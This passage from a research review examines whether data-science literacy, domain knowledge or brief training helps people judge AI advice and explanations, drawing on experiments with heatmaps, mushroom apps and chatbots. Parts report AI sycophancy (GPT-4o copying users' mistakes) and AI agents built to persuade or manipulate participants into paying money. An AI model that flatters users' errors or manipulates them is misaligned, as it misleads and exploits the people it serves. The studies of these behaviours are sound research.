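### Whether extracting the information takes knowledge that users lack

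The argument assumes that people need data-science knowledge to extract the information in an explanation. How far this is true depends on what they are trying to extract. In the Singapore studies described earlier, participants could predict most of a model's outputs by adding up signed bars. This takes very little data-science knowledge, and Naqvi and colleagues found no sign that having more of it helped. Working out what a score means, or noticing that a pattern comes from bad data, is much harder, and most specialists failed at these tasks too.

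Specialists may have failed because data-science knowledge helps little with these harder inferences, in which case the premise is false. Or the knowledge may help, but fewer specialists may have it than their job titles suggest, because someone can build models for years without learning what a SHAP value measures. The exploratory results of Kaur and colleagues support the second interpretation, since more experienced people read the charts better and were more cautious about the model. The high-literacy group's gain from important features in the HR experiment also supports it, subject to the reservations about that group's starting score. Neither result is strong. On present evidence, the premise is plausible for inferences that go beyond what a chart shows directly, but doubtful for simple chart reading.

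The argument also assumes that many users lack the necessary knowledge, but none of these studies tested a representative sample of users. In the HR experiment, 22% of managers fell in the lowest third of the literacy scale, but they rated their own literacy. With the plain dashboard, managers got about half of the five statements right. They may have lacked knowledge, or the dashboard may have given them too little information.

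The survey by Kaur and colleagues provides indirect evidence, because more than nine in ten of the practitioners surveyed in 2020 could not say what the scores in a chart represented. HR managers and doctors are unlikely to have done better. If the necessary knowledge includes this ability, most users almost certainly lack it, but so do most data scientists. That knowledge then looks less like general data-science literacy and more like familiarity with a particular method of explanation.

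If literacy is defined more broadly, as having studied or worked in machine learning, most doctors and loan officers clearly lack it. But this definition also counts the students who trusted unlabelled numbers and the data scientists who accepted a jump at age 38 as literate, which weakens the case that literacy makes explanations understandable. Researchers could settle much of this by giving specialists and ordinary users the same knowledge test and the same explanation.

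## Which prior knowledge goes with better decisions

Knowledge of machine learning, general skill in mathematics and logic, or domain knowledge might help people act on an explanation once they understand it. Most experiments comparing people by prior knowledge date from 2020 to 2024 and used models much weaker than today's. They are therefore better evidence of how people respond to right and wrong advice than of how often people will now receive wrong advice.

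### Mathematics, logic and machine learning

In the most thorough comparison, *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave 175 adults a 22-question knowledge test. Half the questions were about machine learning, such as the difference between training and test data. The other half were about mathematics and logic, including probability, false positives and the difference between correlation and causation. Participants fell into five groups based on their scores. The largest group, with 59 people, scored low on both halves, and only 19 people scored high on both.

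Participants then did two tasks with images. In one they told apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and in the other they judged which of two photographs showed more people. Everyone worked under four conditions:

- no advice
- the model's advice alone
- advice with four optional videos
- advice with the same four videos, which participants had to watch

The videos described the model's design, its training data, its accuracy on similar images and its exact output for the current question, such as the probability it gave each animal. The models were real and 72% to 93% accurate, but Suresh and colleagues chose images so that half of the advice was wrong. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

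| Task | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar animals | 58.7% | 90.7% | 21.9% |
| Crowd sizes | 71.9% | 90.4% | 35.4% |

On crowds, people were right more than twice as often without advice as with wrong advice. Because half the advice was wrong, people with advice averaged about 56% on animals and 63% on crowds, worse than they did without it. If the model had been right 80% of the time and people had treated its advice the same way, they would have scored about 77% on animals and 79% on crowds. Those scores are higher than they got without advice, but slightly lower than the 80% they would have got by accepting all of it.

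The videos did not improve accuracy. Compared with advice alone, compulsory videos raised acceptance of the advice by 8 percentage points on crowds (p = 0.0073) and by a nonsignificant 3.7 points on animals. For each of the four videos, people who watched it accepted both right and wrong advice more often than people who hadn't. Viewing was partly voluntary, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between conditions.

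All five groups were about equally accurate without advice, and all followed the model much more once they saw its answer. Wrong advice significantly lowered accuracy in every group, but among the 19 people who scored high on both halves, it did so only when the videos were compulsory. Those 19 rejected wrong advice more often than every other group except the one with high scores in mathematics and logic and medium scores in machine learning.

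Suresh and colleagues conclude that knowledge of mathematics and logic may matter as much as knowledge of machine learning. Among people with medium machine-learning scores, those who were good at mathematics and logic resisted wrong advice better after the compulsory videos than those who were not (p = 0.0096). Among people with similar scores in mathematics and logic, those with medium machine-learning scores did not differ significantly from those with low ones. These groups had only about 30 to 60 people each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit of machine-learning knowledge. No group had high machine-learning scores and low scores in mathematics and logic, so the experiment also can't separate the effects of the two kinds of knowledge among the highest scorers.

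Data-science literacy includes much of what the mathematics and logic questions tested, so the result doesn't count against it. The result suggests that mathematics and logic may be the useful part of that literacy, and that knowing machine-learning vocabulary adds less.

### Who noticed the warning signs

Half of the wrong advice came with a warning sign. For advice on animals, the sign was that the model had given both options very low and nearly equal probabilities. For advice on crowds, it was a dark, blurred or distorted photograph. People rejected this advice more often than other wrong advice (28% compared with 15% on animals, and 41% compared with 30% on crowds), but they still accepted most of it.

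The video about the model's output should have helped most here, because it showed the low probabilities. On animals, people with high scores in mathematics and logic rejected this advice more often if they had watched the video, whatever their machine-learning score, while people with low scores rejected it less often. A plausible reason is that the high scorers understood what a low probability meant, while the others saw only a detailed, professional-looking presentation. Results on crowds were similar, except that people good at mathematics and logic but weak in machine learning also rejected the advice less often after watching. However, only two of the ten comparisons were statistically significant (p = 0.043 and p = 0.0054), so the pattern may be partly due to chance.

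If the pattern is real, extra information misleads people who can't interpret it and does little harm to those who can. This is one way the effect of explanations could depend on literacy, as the claim about literacy predicts. The videos gave general facts about the system and its confidence, but none showed which parts of an image had influenced the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about feature attributions or saliency maps.

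### AI experience and unread explanations

Prior knowledge can't help people use an explanation they don't read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had 283 people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave an answer, saw a model's suggestion and answered again. The model was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw no explanation, and the rest saw how much each input mattered, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

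In a later round of the study, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling the reader to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% didn't follow it. The model had agreed with all of them on that case, so they had little reason to read further. Across the whole study, people took about half as long over their final answer when the model agreed with them. They were still trying to do the task well, because their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the suggestions, slightly below the model's 73.3%.

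Spillner and colleagues also asked whether participants had experience with AI. The table shows how often participants switched to the model's answer when it differed from their first answer.

| Participants | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, all conditions | 51.0% | 40.2% | 10.8 points |
| AI experience, all conditions | 47.1% | 32.3% | 14.8 points |
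| No AI experience, text explanation | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 points |
| AI experience, text explanation | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 points |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 points |

People without AI experience found text explanations persuasive whether the advice was right or wrong. People with AI experience were more selective about text, but with bar charts, which contained the same kind of information, they switched to wrong advice more often than to right advice.

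Spillner and colleagues ask whether experienced people interpreted the explanations better or were just more sceptical. The results partly support both. Across all conditions, the experienced group was slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, but it also rejected more right advice. At these switching rates, experienced people would end up with more correct answers than less experienced people only if fewer than about two-thirds of the suggestions they disagreed with were right, so with a very accurate model their scepticism would leave them with fewer.

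These percentages are descriptive, and Spillner and colleagues did not test whether the two groups differed in their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Participants also reported their own "experience with AI" as a yes or no. In 2025 that could have meant building models or using a chatbot to write emails, so the answer is a poor measure of data-science literacy.

### How domain knowledge lets people override a model

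People who know the subject can compare a model's advice with their own view of the case. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) tested whether such knowledge matters by using two tasks. 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and 561 judged whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject. Each person judged 32 cases before and after seeing a model's prediction, either alone or with one of four kinds of explanation. The effects of the explanations differed greatly between the tasks. Domain knowledge is one possible reason, but crime and forestry data differ in many other ways, and people who feel familiar with crime may not be good at predicting it.

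A small study, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), shows more directly how domain knowledge enters a decision. Its 26 participants thought aloud while using a model's advice. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then saw half of them with a feature attribution and half with two similar past cases, each shown with the model's prediction and the correct answer.

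Some participants overrode the model because they already had a firm view of the answer. One who knew that some truck drivers earn well said, "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." Others found a fault in the explanation. When the model predicted that an "adjunct clinical lecturer" was a professor, one participant noticed that the explanation highlighted "university" but not "adjunct", and took this as a sign that the prediction was wrong. Both kinds of override require knowledge of jobs and pay.

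Participants also rejected predictions that seemed unreliable, for instance because the model had been wrong about both of the similar cases. People can do this without knowing anything about the subject. Data-science knowledge gives them further reasons for doubt, and most of the participants who mentioned general weaknesses of models, such as gender bias, had machine-learning experience.

| Task | Person alone | With feature attribution | With similar cases | Model alone |
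|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

Only the similar cases led to complementary performance. Copying the correct answer of the most similar case would have scored 63% on income and 60% on profession, so the cases weren't simply revealing the answer. The feature attributions sometimes led people to set aside what they already knew. When the model was wrong about someone's profession and the participant had answered correctly on their own, the participant kept the right answer 41% of the time with a feature attribution and 75% with similar cases. One participant complained that the highlighting made them "think less".

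This is some evidence against the view that data-science literacy is sufficient. Nearly three-quarters of the participants said they often used machine-learning tools or were experts, yet they were not significantly more accurate with feature attributions than unaided. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of participants' backgrounds, but 26 people are too few to rule one out. The study also had no condition with the prediction alone, so some of the harm that appears in the table to come from the explanations may have come from the wrong predictions.

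Similar cases appeared to help people with the least domain knowledge most. The five people with the lowest unaided scores rose from 44% to 70% with similar cases and to 53% with feature attributions. Chance may account for some of the rise, as with the HR managers who started unusually low, but not for the difference between the two types of explanation.

In the earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, by contrast, feature attributions supported appropriate reliance better than examples did. Chen and colleagues suggest this was because Wang and Yin showed only examples that the model had predicted correctly, so participants never saw the most useful warning sign, an example that the model had predicted incorrectly.

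### Factory workers and radiologists

The strongest evidence that explanations can help people who aren't data scientists comes from two randomised experiments with professionals. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and 113 American radiologists check 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, which were present in seven. All participants saw the model's score from 0 to 100 for each image, with scores below 90 indicating a possible problem. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a saliency heatmap that marked the suspicious areas.

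Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of problem images that people identified and the share of clear images that they passed. People cannot score well on this measure by approving everything.

| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
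| Right advice accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

Heatmaps raised the workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and the radiologists' by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3). These effects are large compared with the averages in the meta-analyses described earlier, and neither group took longer to decide.

The workers clearly got better at telling right advice from wrong, accepting more of the right advice and less of the wrong. The radiologists accepted more of both. They found about 90% of lesions both with and without the heatmap, so their whole gain came from raising fewer false alarms. The published rates imply about four fewer false alarms per radiologist among the 43 clear X-rays.

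The model made too few errors to test precisely how people handled them. Its accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. The average worker therefore gained about ten correct decisions by accepting more right advice, but only half a decision by rejecting more wrong advice. The radiologists accepted more wrong advice, but this amounts to only about one X-ray for every three radiologists. The heatmaps mainly stopped professionals from overruling the model when it was right.

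### Whether the heatmaps refute the claim

The factory workers' gain challenges the strictest reading of the claim, that data-science literacy is necessary. They rejected more wrong advice, so the explanations did more than persuade them to follow the AI.

Senoner and colleagues did not test what the workers knew about data, and some of the quality engineers and team leaders in the group may have known statistics. The benefit remained after adjusting for self-reported IT skills, but those are different from knowledge of data. Senoner and colleagues say that such workers typically don't know explanation methods. They also repeated the circuit-board task with people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, whose balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points (2.8 to 9.7). Hidden expertise in data science is unlikely to have produced the gains in both groups.

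These heatmaps were very easy to interpret. They marked places where a board seemed to differ from a faultless one. According to an earlier version of the paper, every factory worker also had a picture of a faultless board for comparison. A worker could look at the marked spot, see whether a component was missing and decide, without considering how the model worked. Such a heatmap shows people where to look as much as it explains the model's output. A loan officer can't check a feature attribution this way, because looking at an applicant's debt ratio doesn't show whether the applicant will default.

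This reply defends only a narrower claim, that data-science literacy may be necessary when users can't check the explanation directly against the case. Literacy is not necessary for every kind of explanation, unless the factory workers and the online workers all already had it. The experiments also don't show whether literate workers would have gained more, since Senoner and colleagues did not compare people by data-science knowledge.

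The results also provide only weak evidence that domain knowledge helps. Senoner and colleagues expected experts to benefit because they could compare the heatmap with what they knew. But the factory workers gained only 1.4 points more than the online workers, and the standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 7. The two groups also differed in pay, setting and motivation. On this task, people seem to have needed neither data-science knowledge nor much experience of circuit boards to benefit from the heatmap.

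### When clinicians gained little

In an experiment on diagnosing hospital patients, published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. Senoner and colleagues report that the explanations raised accuracy by 1.5 points over predictions alone. They suggest that this was smaller than the gain in their own study because participants also saw explanations from the biased model and may have trusted the system less as a result.

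The two findings are compatible because the radiologists in the heatmap experiment gained by accepting a good model's advice more often, which would be the wrong response to a biased model. Medical training evidently doesn't guarantee that a clinician will recognise a bad reason in an explanation.

Averages can also hide large differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. The participants first worked alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation paired parts of the image with similar parts of earlier images from pregnancies of known length.

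The model's estimates reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3, but this further change was not significant (p = 0.6). Six clinicians improved with explanations and four got worse, and individual changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. One clinician whose error grew by 4.4 days wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most of the group would have done better by relying on it more.

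Nicolson and colleagues found that age, clinical experience and earlier experience with AI did not predict which clinicians would benefit. The only predictor was whether clinicians said afterwards that the explanations had helped (r = −0.74, meaning that those who found them helpful tended to make smaller errors). But with ten participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could have detected only very strong predictors. Everyone also saw the three stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the changes.

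None of the clinicians had used heatmaps for image analysis before, so the study couldn't compare people who knew how to read one with people who didn't. Their domain knowledge also fit the task poorly, because sonographers normally estimate age by measuring structures such as head circumference and aren't trained to do it by eye. An explanation based on visual resemblance gave them little to compare with their usual measurements.

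It isn't clear that users with more expertise should benefit more from explanations. Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on X-rays in which explanations helped physicians who weren't specialists in the task but did not significantly help specialists, who may have had less to gain. The explanations were annotations by human experts, so they were probably better than a typical saliency map. Studies that compare experts with novices may disagree because experts are better able to judge an explanation but need it less. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review from 2026, also found both positive and negative effects of explainability across medical studies.

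### What differences between people cannot show

None of these researchers assigned knowledge at random. Senoner and colleagues randomly assigned the heatmaps, so their experiments show that the heatmaps caused the gains, but not which knowledge the gains depended on. Suresh and colleagues varied the advice and the videos, but not how much mathematics participants already knew.

Differences in attention alone could produce some of the correlation that Suresh and colleagues found. Participants who hurried to collect their $10 gift card could have scored badly on the knowledge test and then accepted whatever the model suggested. The researchers repeated eight questions and removed participants whose answers were mostly inconsistent, which would exclude people who clicked at random but not those who were mildly careless. They acknowledge that they couldn't ensure that participants paid attention.

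Education is another possible cause. People who do well in mathematics have often spent years learning to question an answer before accepting it, and a short course might teach the same facts about probability without teaching that habit. In that case, mathematical skill would help in choosing who should oversee a model, but teaching probability to existing staff would change little.

The studies that found no correlation are no more conclusive. The samples of ten clinicians and 26 people thinking aloud were very small. The experiment on identifying mushrooms also found no significant effect of prior knowledge, but a real effect can go undetected when few participants have much of that knowledge.

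## Whether teaching machine learning in general improves decisions

Researchers can teach machine learning to some people and not to others to test whether the knowledge itself improves decisions. Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin studied this question in laypeople in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). The most direct test of general training, which teaches how machine learning works and fails without reference to a particular model, is an experiment involving mushrooms.

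### A lesson crossed with explanations

In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) ran a virtual mushroom hunt with 410 people. Participants imagined collecting enough mushrooms for a stew. They saw photographs of species with lookalikes, some of them poisonous, alongside the output of a fictitious phone app, and said whether each mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it. The app listed the most likely species with a percentage for each, stated which were edible and gave an overall edibility score. Its predictions came from a real image classifier that the researchers had deliberately left weak enough to make mistakes.

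The experiment crossed a lesson with explanations in the 2 × 2 design described earlier. To explain each predicted species, the app showed the picture that the model treated as most similar to the photograph and a heatmap made with Grad-CAM, a common method for producing saliency maps.

The lesson gave basic information on how the AI worked in general. According to the team's own account, *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, they reasoned that people who know what a system can do can better judge how far to trust it. Everyone also took two tests before the hunt, one on mushrooms and one on AI.

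People who saw explanations made significantly more correct decisions, and their trust in the app was better calibrated. The lesson had no significant effect on performance. Neither did knowledge of AI or mushrooms, which surprised Leichtmann and colleagues. If users needed to understand machine learning before explanations could help them, the lesson should have improved performance at least among people who saw explanations.

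### What the missing effect rules out

An experiment with about 205 people taught and 205 untaught could have detected a moderate effect of the lesson but not a small one. The standard error of the difference is roughly 0.10 standard deviations, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.28 standard deviations, three times the average benefit of explanations in Haag's meta-analysis.

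The claim about literacy concerns the interaction between the lesson and the explanations. The interaction's standard error is twice that of the lesson's overall effect, so the interaction would have to reach about 0.55 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. If the lesson helps only people who see explanations, its average effect across all participants is half the interaction. The absence of an overall effect is therefore some evidence against an interaction of half a standard deviation or more, but much smaller interactions could still exist.

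A weak lesson would produce a small interaction even if literacy were essential. In the earlier example, explanations improved decisions by six points, but only for literate users, and about 420 participants were enough to detect the interaction. If nobody was literate beforehand and the lesson made only one person in five literate, the interaction would shrink to 1.2 points, and researchers would need about 10,500 participants to detect it.

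The lesson may have taught people little. After the hunt, participants took a third test, on how AI applies to identifying mushrooms. Their scores correlated so strongly with their scores on the first AI test that the researchers came to regard the third test as unnecessary. We would expect this if people understood about as much at the end of the experiment as at the start, but the correlation could also be strong if the lesson raised all the taught participants' scores by a similar amount.

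The finding on prior AI knowledge has a different weakness. Mycologists helped write the mushroom test, but the researchers based the AI test on their own intuition and their experience of explaining AI to the public. They tried it on friends, colleagues and relatives to make sure the questions ranged from easy to very hard. If the test measured data-science literacy poorly, the results would understate any benefit that literate participants got from the explanations.

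### Whether the explanations were too easy

In 2021 the same team repeated the experiment, without the lesson, at Ars Electronica, a festival of art, technology and society in Linz, Austria (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*). The 328 visitors who took part played a game in which they walked through an artificial indoor forest with a tablet and each had to find and scan ten model mushrooms, which the app analysed. As before, visitors who saw explanations judged edibility better and made better decisions about what to pick.

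Nobody at the festival had received the lesson, so people can benefit from these explanations without it. Some visitors may already have known a good deal about AI, since a festival of this kind probably attracts people interested in technology. Explanations significantly affected trust in the app online but not at the festival, so the gain in correct decisions was the more dependable result.

In informal conversations afterwards, most visitors who had seen explanations said they had looked mainly at the similar pictures. The researchers got the impression that most people found the heatmaps hard to understand and use. Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, then tested the two parts separately on 501 people online. One group saw no explanation, one saw similar pictures, one saw heatmaps, and one saw a new kind of explanation that named the visual concepts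 the model had responded to and showed where they were. Similar pictures improved decisions most, and Humer and colleagues concluded that heatmaps might help users less than expected.

This helps explain why a lesson on AI might add nothing. When the app predicts a parasol mushroom and shows a picture of one, users can compare its cap and stem with those of the mushroom they found, much as they would with a field guide. They don't need to know how the model works, and the picture gives beginners some of the domain knowledge they lack. People can check this explanation directly against the case, as with the factory workers' heatmaps.

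Literacy was more likely to make a difference with the heatmaps, because people struggled with them. But in the original experiment, participants always saw heatmaps together with similar pictures, so those who couldn't read a heatmap had something easier to use. A better experiment would teach half the participants what a heatmap can and cannot show, and then compare heatmaps alone with predictions alone.

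The choice of mushrooms may also have favoured untrained users. The researchers selected cases from hundreds of predictions and explanations, and in the follow-up they made sure to include both reassuring explanations and suspicious ones, such as heatmaps that highlighted only the background. The explanations seemed to work best when a reassuring one accompanied a right prediction or a suspicious one accompanied a wrong prediction. A user who goes by appearances will make a mistake when a wrong prediction comes with a reassuring explanation. Knowing how models fail might be more useful in such cases, but none of the mushroom experiments tested whether teaching helps people with them.

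### Lessons for people who use language models

The mushroom app gave every user the same predictions, but a chatbot's advice depends partly on what the user types. Training can therefore improve decisions by improving the advice as well as by helping people judge it. In the formula for joint accuracy, training can raise *p*, the share of advice that is right, as well as change how often people accept right and wrong advice.

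In three experiments, researchers taught people about language models and then observed them using one. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues gave French middle-school students a two-hour workshop (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026). Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene trained adults to guard against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong (*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, 2026). Fan, Ge and colleagues had adults play the part of a language model being trained (*Train Yourself as an LLM*, 2026).

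| Experiment | Knowledge | Behaviour | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerc and colleagues, 116 students | No test of knowledge; self-ratings hardly changed | Students questioned incomplete answers more often | Slightly higher scores |
| Koyuturk and colleagues, 60 adults | No test of knowledge | The assistant copied users' mistakes less closely | No significant change |
| Fan and colleagues, 274 adults | Higher self-rated AI literacy | Fewer people did what the AI wanted | Not measured against right answers |

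The three experiments tested whether brief teaching can change how people deal with AI advice. None of them varied whether people saw an explanation, so they can't show that literacy makes explanations more useful.

### A workshop on questioning the answer

The students, aged about 13 to 15, learned how language models generate text, why they make mistakes and why a fluent answer may still be wrong. They also criticised model outputs together and, in small groups, predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it and revised it. Two days later, 116 students, of whom 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not, each solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Every problem came with a suggested prompt, but the students did not know that three of the six prompts left out information the model needed.

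| Measure | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Students from the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Most clearly, they asked twice as many follow-up questions after incomplete prompts. They also rejected more of those prompts, but this was partly because they were more reluctant to accept suggestions in general. Workshop students correctly accepted complete prompts or rejected incomplete ones 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the other students. The groups did not differ significantly on a standard measure of how well students told the two kinds of prompt apart (p = 0.15).

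Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly strengthened the link between noticing a problem and acting on it. If so, it helped students act on information more than it helped them extract it. The evidence is exploratory. In the workshop group, students who distinguished the prompts better also got better final scores, but this relationship was not reliable in the other group.

The 1.1-point gain in final scores is small, at about 0.3 standard deviations, and uncertain. The researchers' rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.040, but the published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 2.4 points. The school assigned whole classes according to their timetables, so the workshop classes may already have been better at science. The analysis also treated classmates as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

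Even if the gain is real, knowledge of machine learning may not have caused it, because the workshop combined facts about language models with practice in checking answers. The facts alone might have helped little, as in the mushroom experiment. Students also rated their own familiarity with generative AI, including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits, and these ratings had almost no correlation with their final scores (0.01).

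Other short courses have apparently failed. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, *Short-term AI literacy intervention…*, in which a brief course failed to make people less likely to follow ChatGPT's wrong advice. That study was about over-reliance, whereas the French students' clearest improvement was in asking further questions.

### Training against sycophancy

The 60 adults in the sycophancy experiment averaged 50 years old and had little experience with chatbots. They ranked items in imaginary survival situations, first alone and then after discussing the problem with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Researchers scored each ranking by how closely its top six items matched those chosen by experts. Participants did two tasks before the training and two after.

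In the first tasks, users' first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that were not in the experts' top six. The more of these items a user started with, the more of them the chatbot recommended, and users whose errors it repeated ended up with worse final rankings.

Everyone then watched a short video on AI literacy that also warned about sycophancy. A second video taught 28 people to write clearer prompts. The other 32 watched a different one, which taught them to notice when the assistant was agreeing with them and to counter it, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt, asking the assistant to criticise their ideas and requesting evidence.

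After the sycophancy training, the assistant was much less likely to put a user's wrong item in exactly the position the user had chosen. The odds fell by about three-quarters relative to the change in the other group (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But the assistant did not become less likely to include the wrong items somewhere in its advice (p = 0.71), and changing an item's position doesn't help much if it should not be on the list at all. Final rankings did not improve significantly.

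The lack of improvement is only weak evidence that the training doesn't help, because a study with groups this small can reliably detect only large differences. A simple comparison of 28 people with 32 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, although measuring each person several times makes somewhat smaller effects detectable. The reduction in copying is also uncertain. A related measure was how closely the assistant's order for the wrong items matched the user's. The trained group started well above the other group on this measure, so some of its later fall may have been a return to a more typical level.

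The experiment also can't measure the effect of general AI literacy, because both groups watched the same introductory video. It compares a specific lesson on sycophancy with a lesson on clear prompts. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that AI literacy and prompting may not be enough without changes to the AI systems.

### Playing a model in training

Fan and colleagues recruited 274 American adults online and taught about half of them with a game called LLMimic. Players went through three stages that companies use to train a language model, in which they predicted the next word in a text, imitated example answers to questions, and chose which of two responses would earn a higher reward. A wrong choice raised the player's "loss", the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The others watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

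Afterwards, players rated their own AI literacy 3.8 points out of 70 higher than the video group did (0.58 standard deviations). The scale was a shortened version of MAILS, the self-rating questionnaire whose scores barely correlate with tests of knowledge. So players may have learned a lot, or the game may just have made them feel more competent.

Each participant then talked to an AI agent trying to influence them. One agent asked for donations to the charity Save the Children, another tried to get money for no specific cause, by any means, and a third recommended hotels and promoted some as "featured". Participants counted as persuaded if they paid or chose the promoted hotel. Compared with the video, the game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%). For example, if half the video watchers had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been.

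The proportion of people persuaded was lower among players in all three situations, but that doesn't necessarily mean players made better decisions. Refusing to pay the malicious agent was sensible, whereas giving money to Save the Children is not a mistake, and a featured hotel might have been a good choice. Players who did pay gave more to the charity than payers in the video group ($72 compared with $63 on average) and less to the malicious agent ($43 compared with $61). Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that players were discriminating between requests and not merely unwilling to spend. However, these amounts come only from people who chose to pay, and the game affected who paid, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable.

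The game also covered manipulation directly. Its examples included manipulative text. Players wrote persuasive messages about losing weight and saw how models use emotional appeals. These lessons may have prepared players for the agents they met next more than the general account of how companies train models did.

### When a lesson only makes people warier

Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, both among people who played the game and among those who watched the history video. Fan and colleagues suggest this was because the game and the video both mentioned AI's limitations. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) reports an experiment with 234 people that tested a more demanding exercise, which used debugging to teach participants about an AI system's limits. The exercise did not lead to more appropriate reliance and could make people rely less on the system.

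Whether extra caution helps depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose a lesson makes people equally less willing to accept right advice and wrong advice, so that both *a* and *b* fall by an amount *d*. From the formula for tasks with two options, joint accuracy changes by

−*p·d* + (1 − *p*)*d* = *d*(1 − 2*p*)

If training makes people accept right and wrong advice less often by the same amount, joint accuracy falls whenever the model is right more than half the time. For example, if a course on the failures of AI cut both acceptance rates by ten percentage points for the doctor who saw only the pneumonia model's prediction, joint accuracy would drop from 0.78 to 0.72. With a model that is right 80% of the time, the doctor's acceptance of wrong advice would have to fall four times as far as acceptance of right advice to keep joint accuracy the same.

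A general course can teach doctors that models sometimes recognise the scanner instead of the disease, but not how often this model does so or on which patients. Doctors who remember only the warning have reason to doubt all its predictions roughly equally, including the 800 in 1,000 that are right.

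## Whether teaching users about a particular model improves decisions

Model-specific training teaches people the patterns, strengths and errors of the model they will work with, so a doctor can learn which predictions to doubt. Suppose the pneumonia model is right for 720 of the 800 patients X-rayed on a fixed scanner, but for only 80 of the 200 X-rayed on a portable one. A doctor who knows this can accept the model's advice on the first group and diagnose the second unaided, without needing to know how models learn. If the doctor alone is right for 75% of patients in either group, that makes 720 + 150 = 870 correct diagnoses, compared with 800 from accepting all the advice.

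The rule, like the clerk's knowledge of the handwriting program, may be useless or even harmful with another model. Suppose the hospital buys a new model that is also right for 80% of patients, but is right for 180 of those 200 patients scanned on portable machines. A doctor who still follows the old rule gets only 150 of them right, and joint accuracy is 0.77. Someone who knew machine learning would know that the old rule needed checking, even without knowing the new model's weaknesses.

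### Why "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested teaching users about a particular model, using 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and half were by online workers who had only imagined a stay. People find it hard to tell the two apart, but a linear model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, was right 86.3% of the time. BERT, an early deep-learning language model, was right 90.9% of the time.

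The linear model treats the word "Chicago" as a strong sign of a fake review because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention more specific places. An explanation that only highlights "Chicago" in red omits this reason and may well baffle a user, since real guests at a Chicago hotel also mention the city. Knowing the reason helps the user see where the clue would fail. Lai and colleagues point out that "Chicago" in a review of a New York hotel may be a specific comparison.

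Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks in which models emulate people, such as recognising objects in photographs, from tasks in which models discover patterns that people don't know. In the first kind, users can compare an explanation with what they see, but in the second they may have no relevant domain knowledge until somebody teaches them the pattern.

### Guidelines and example-based tutorials

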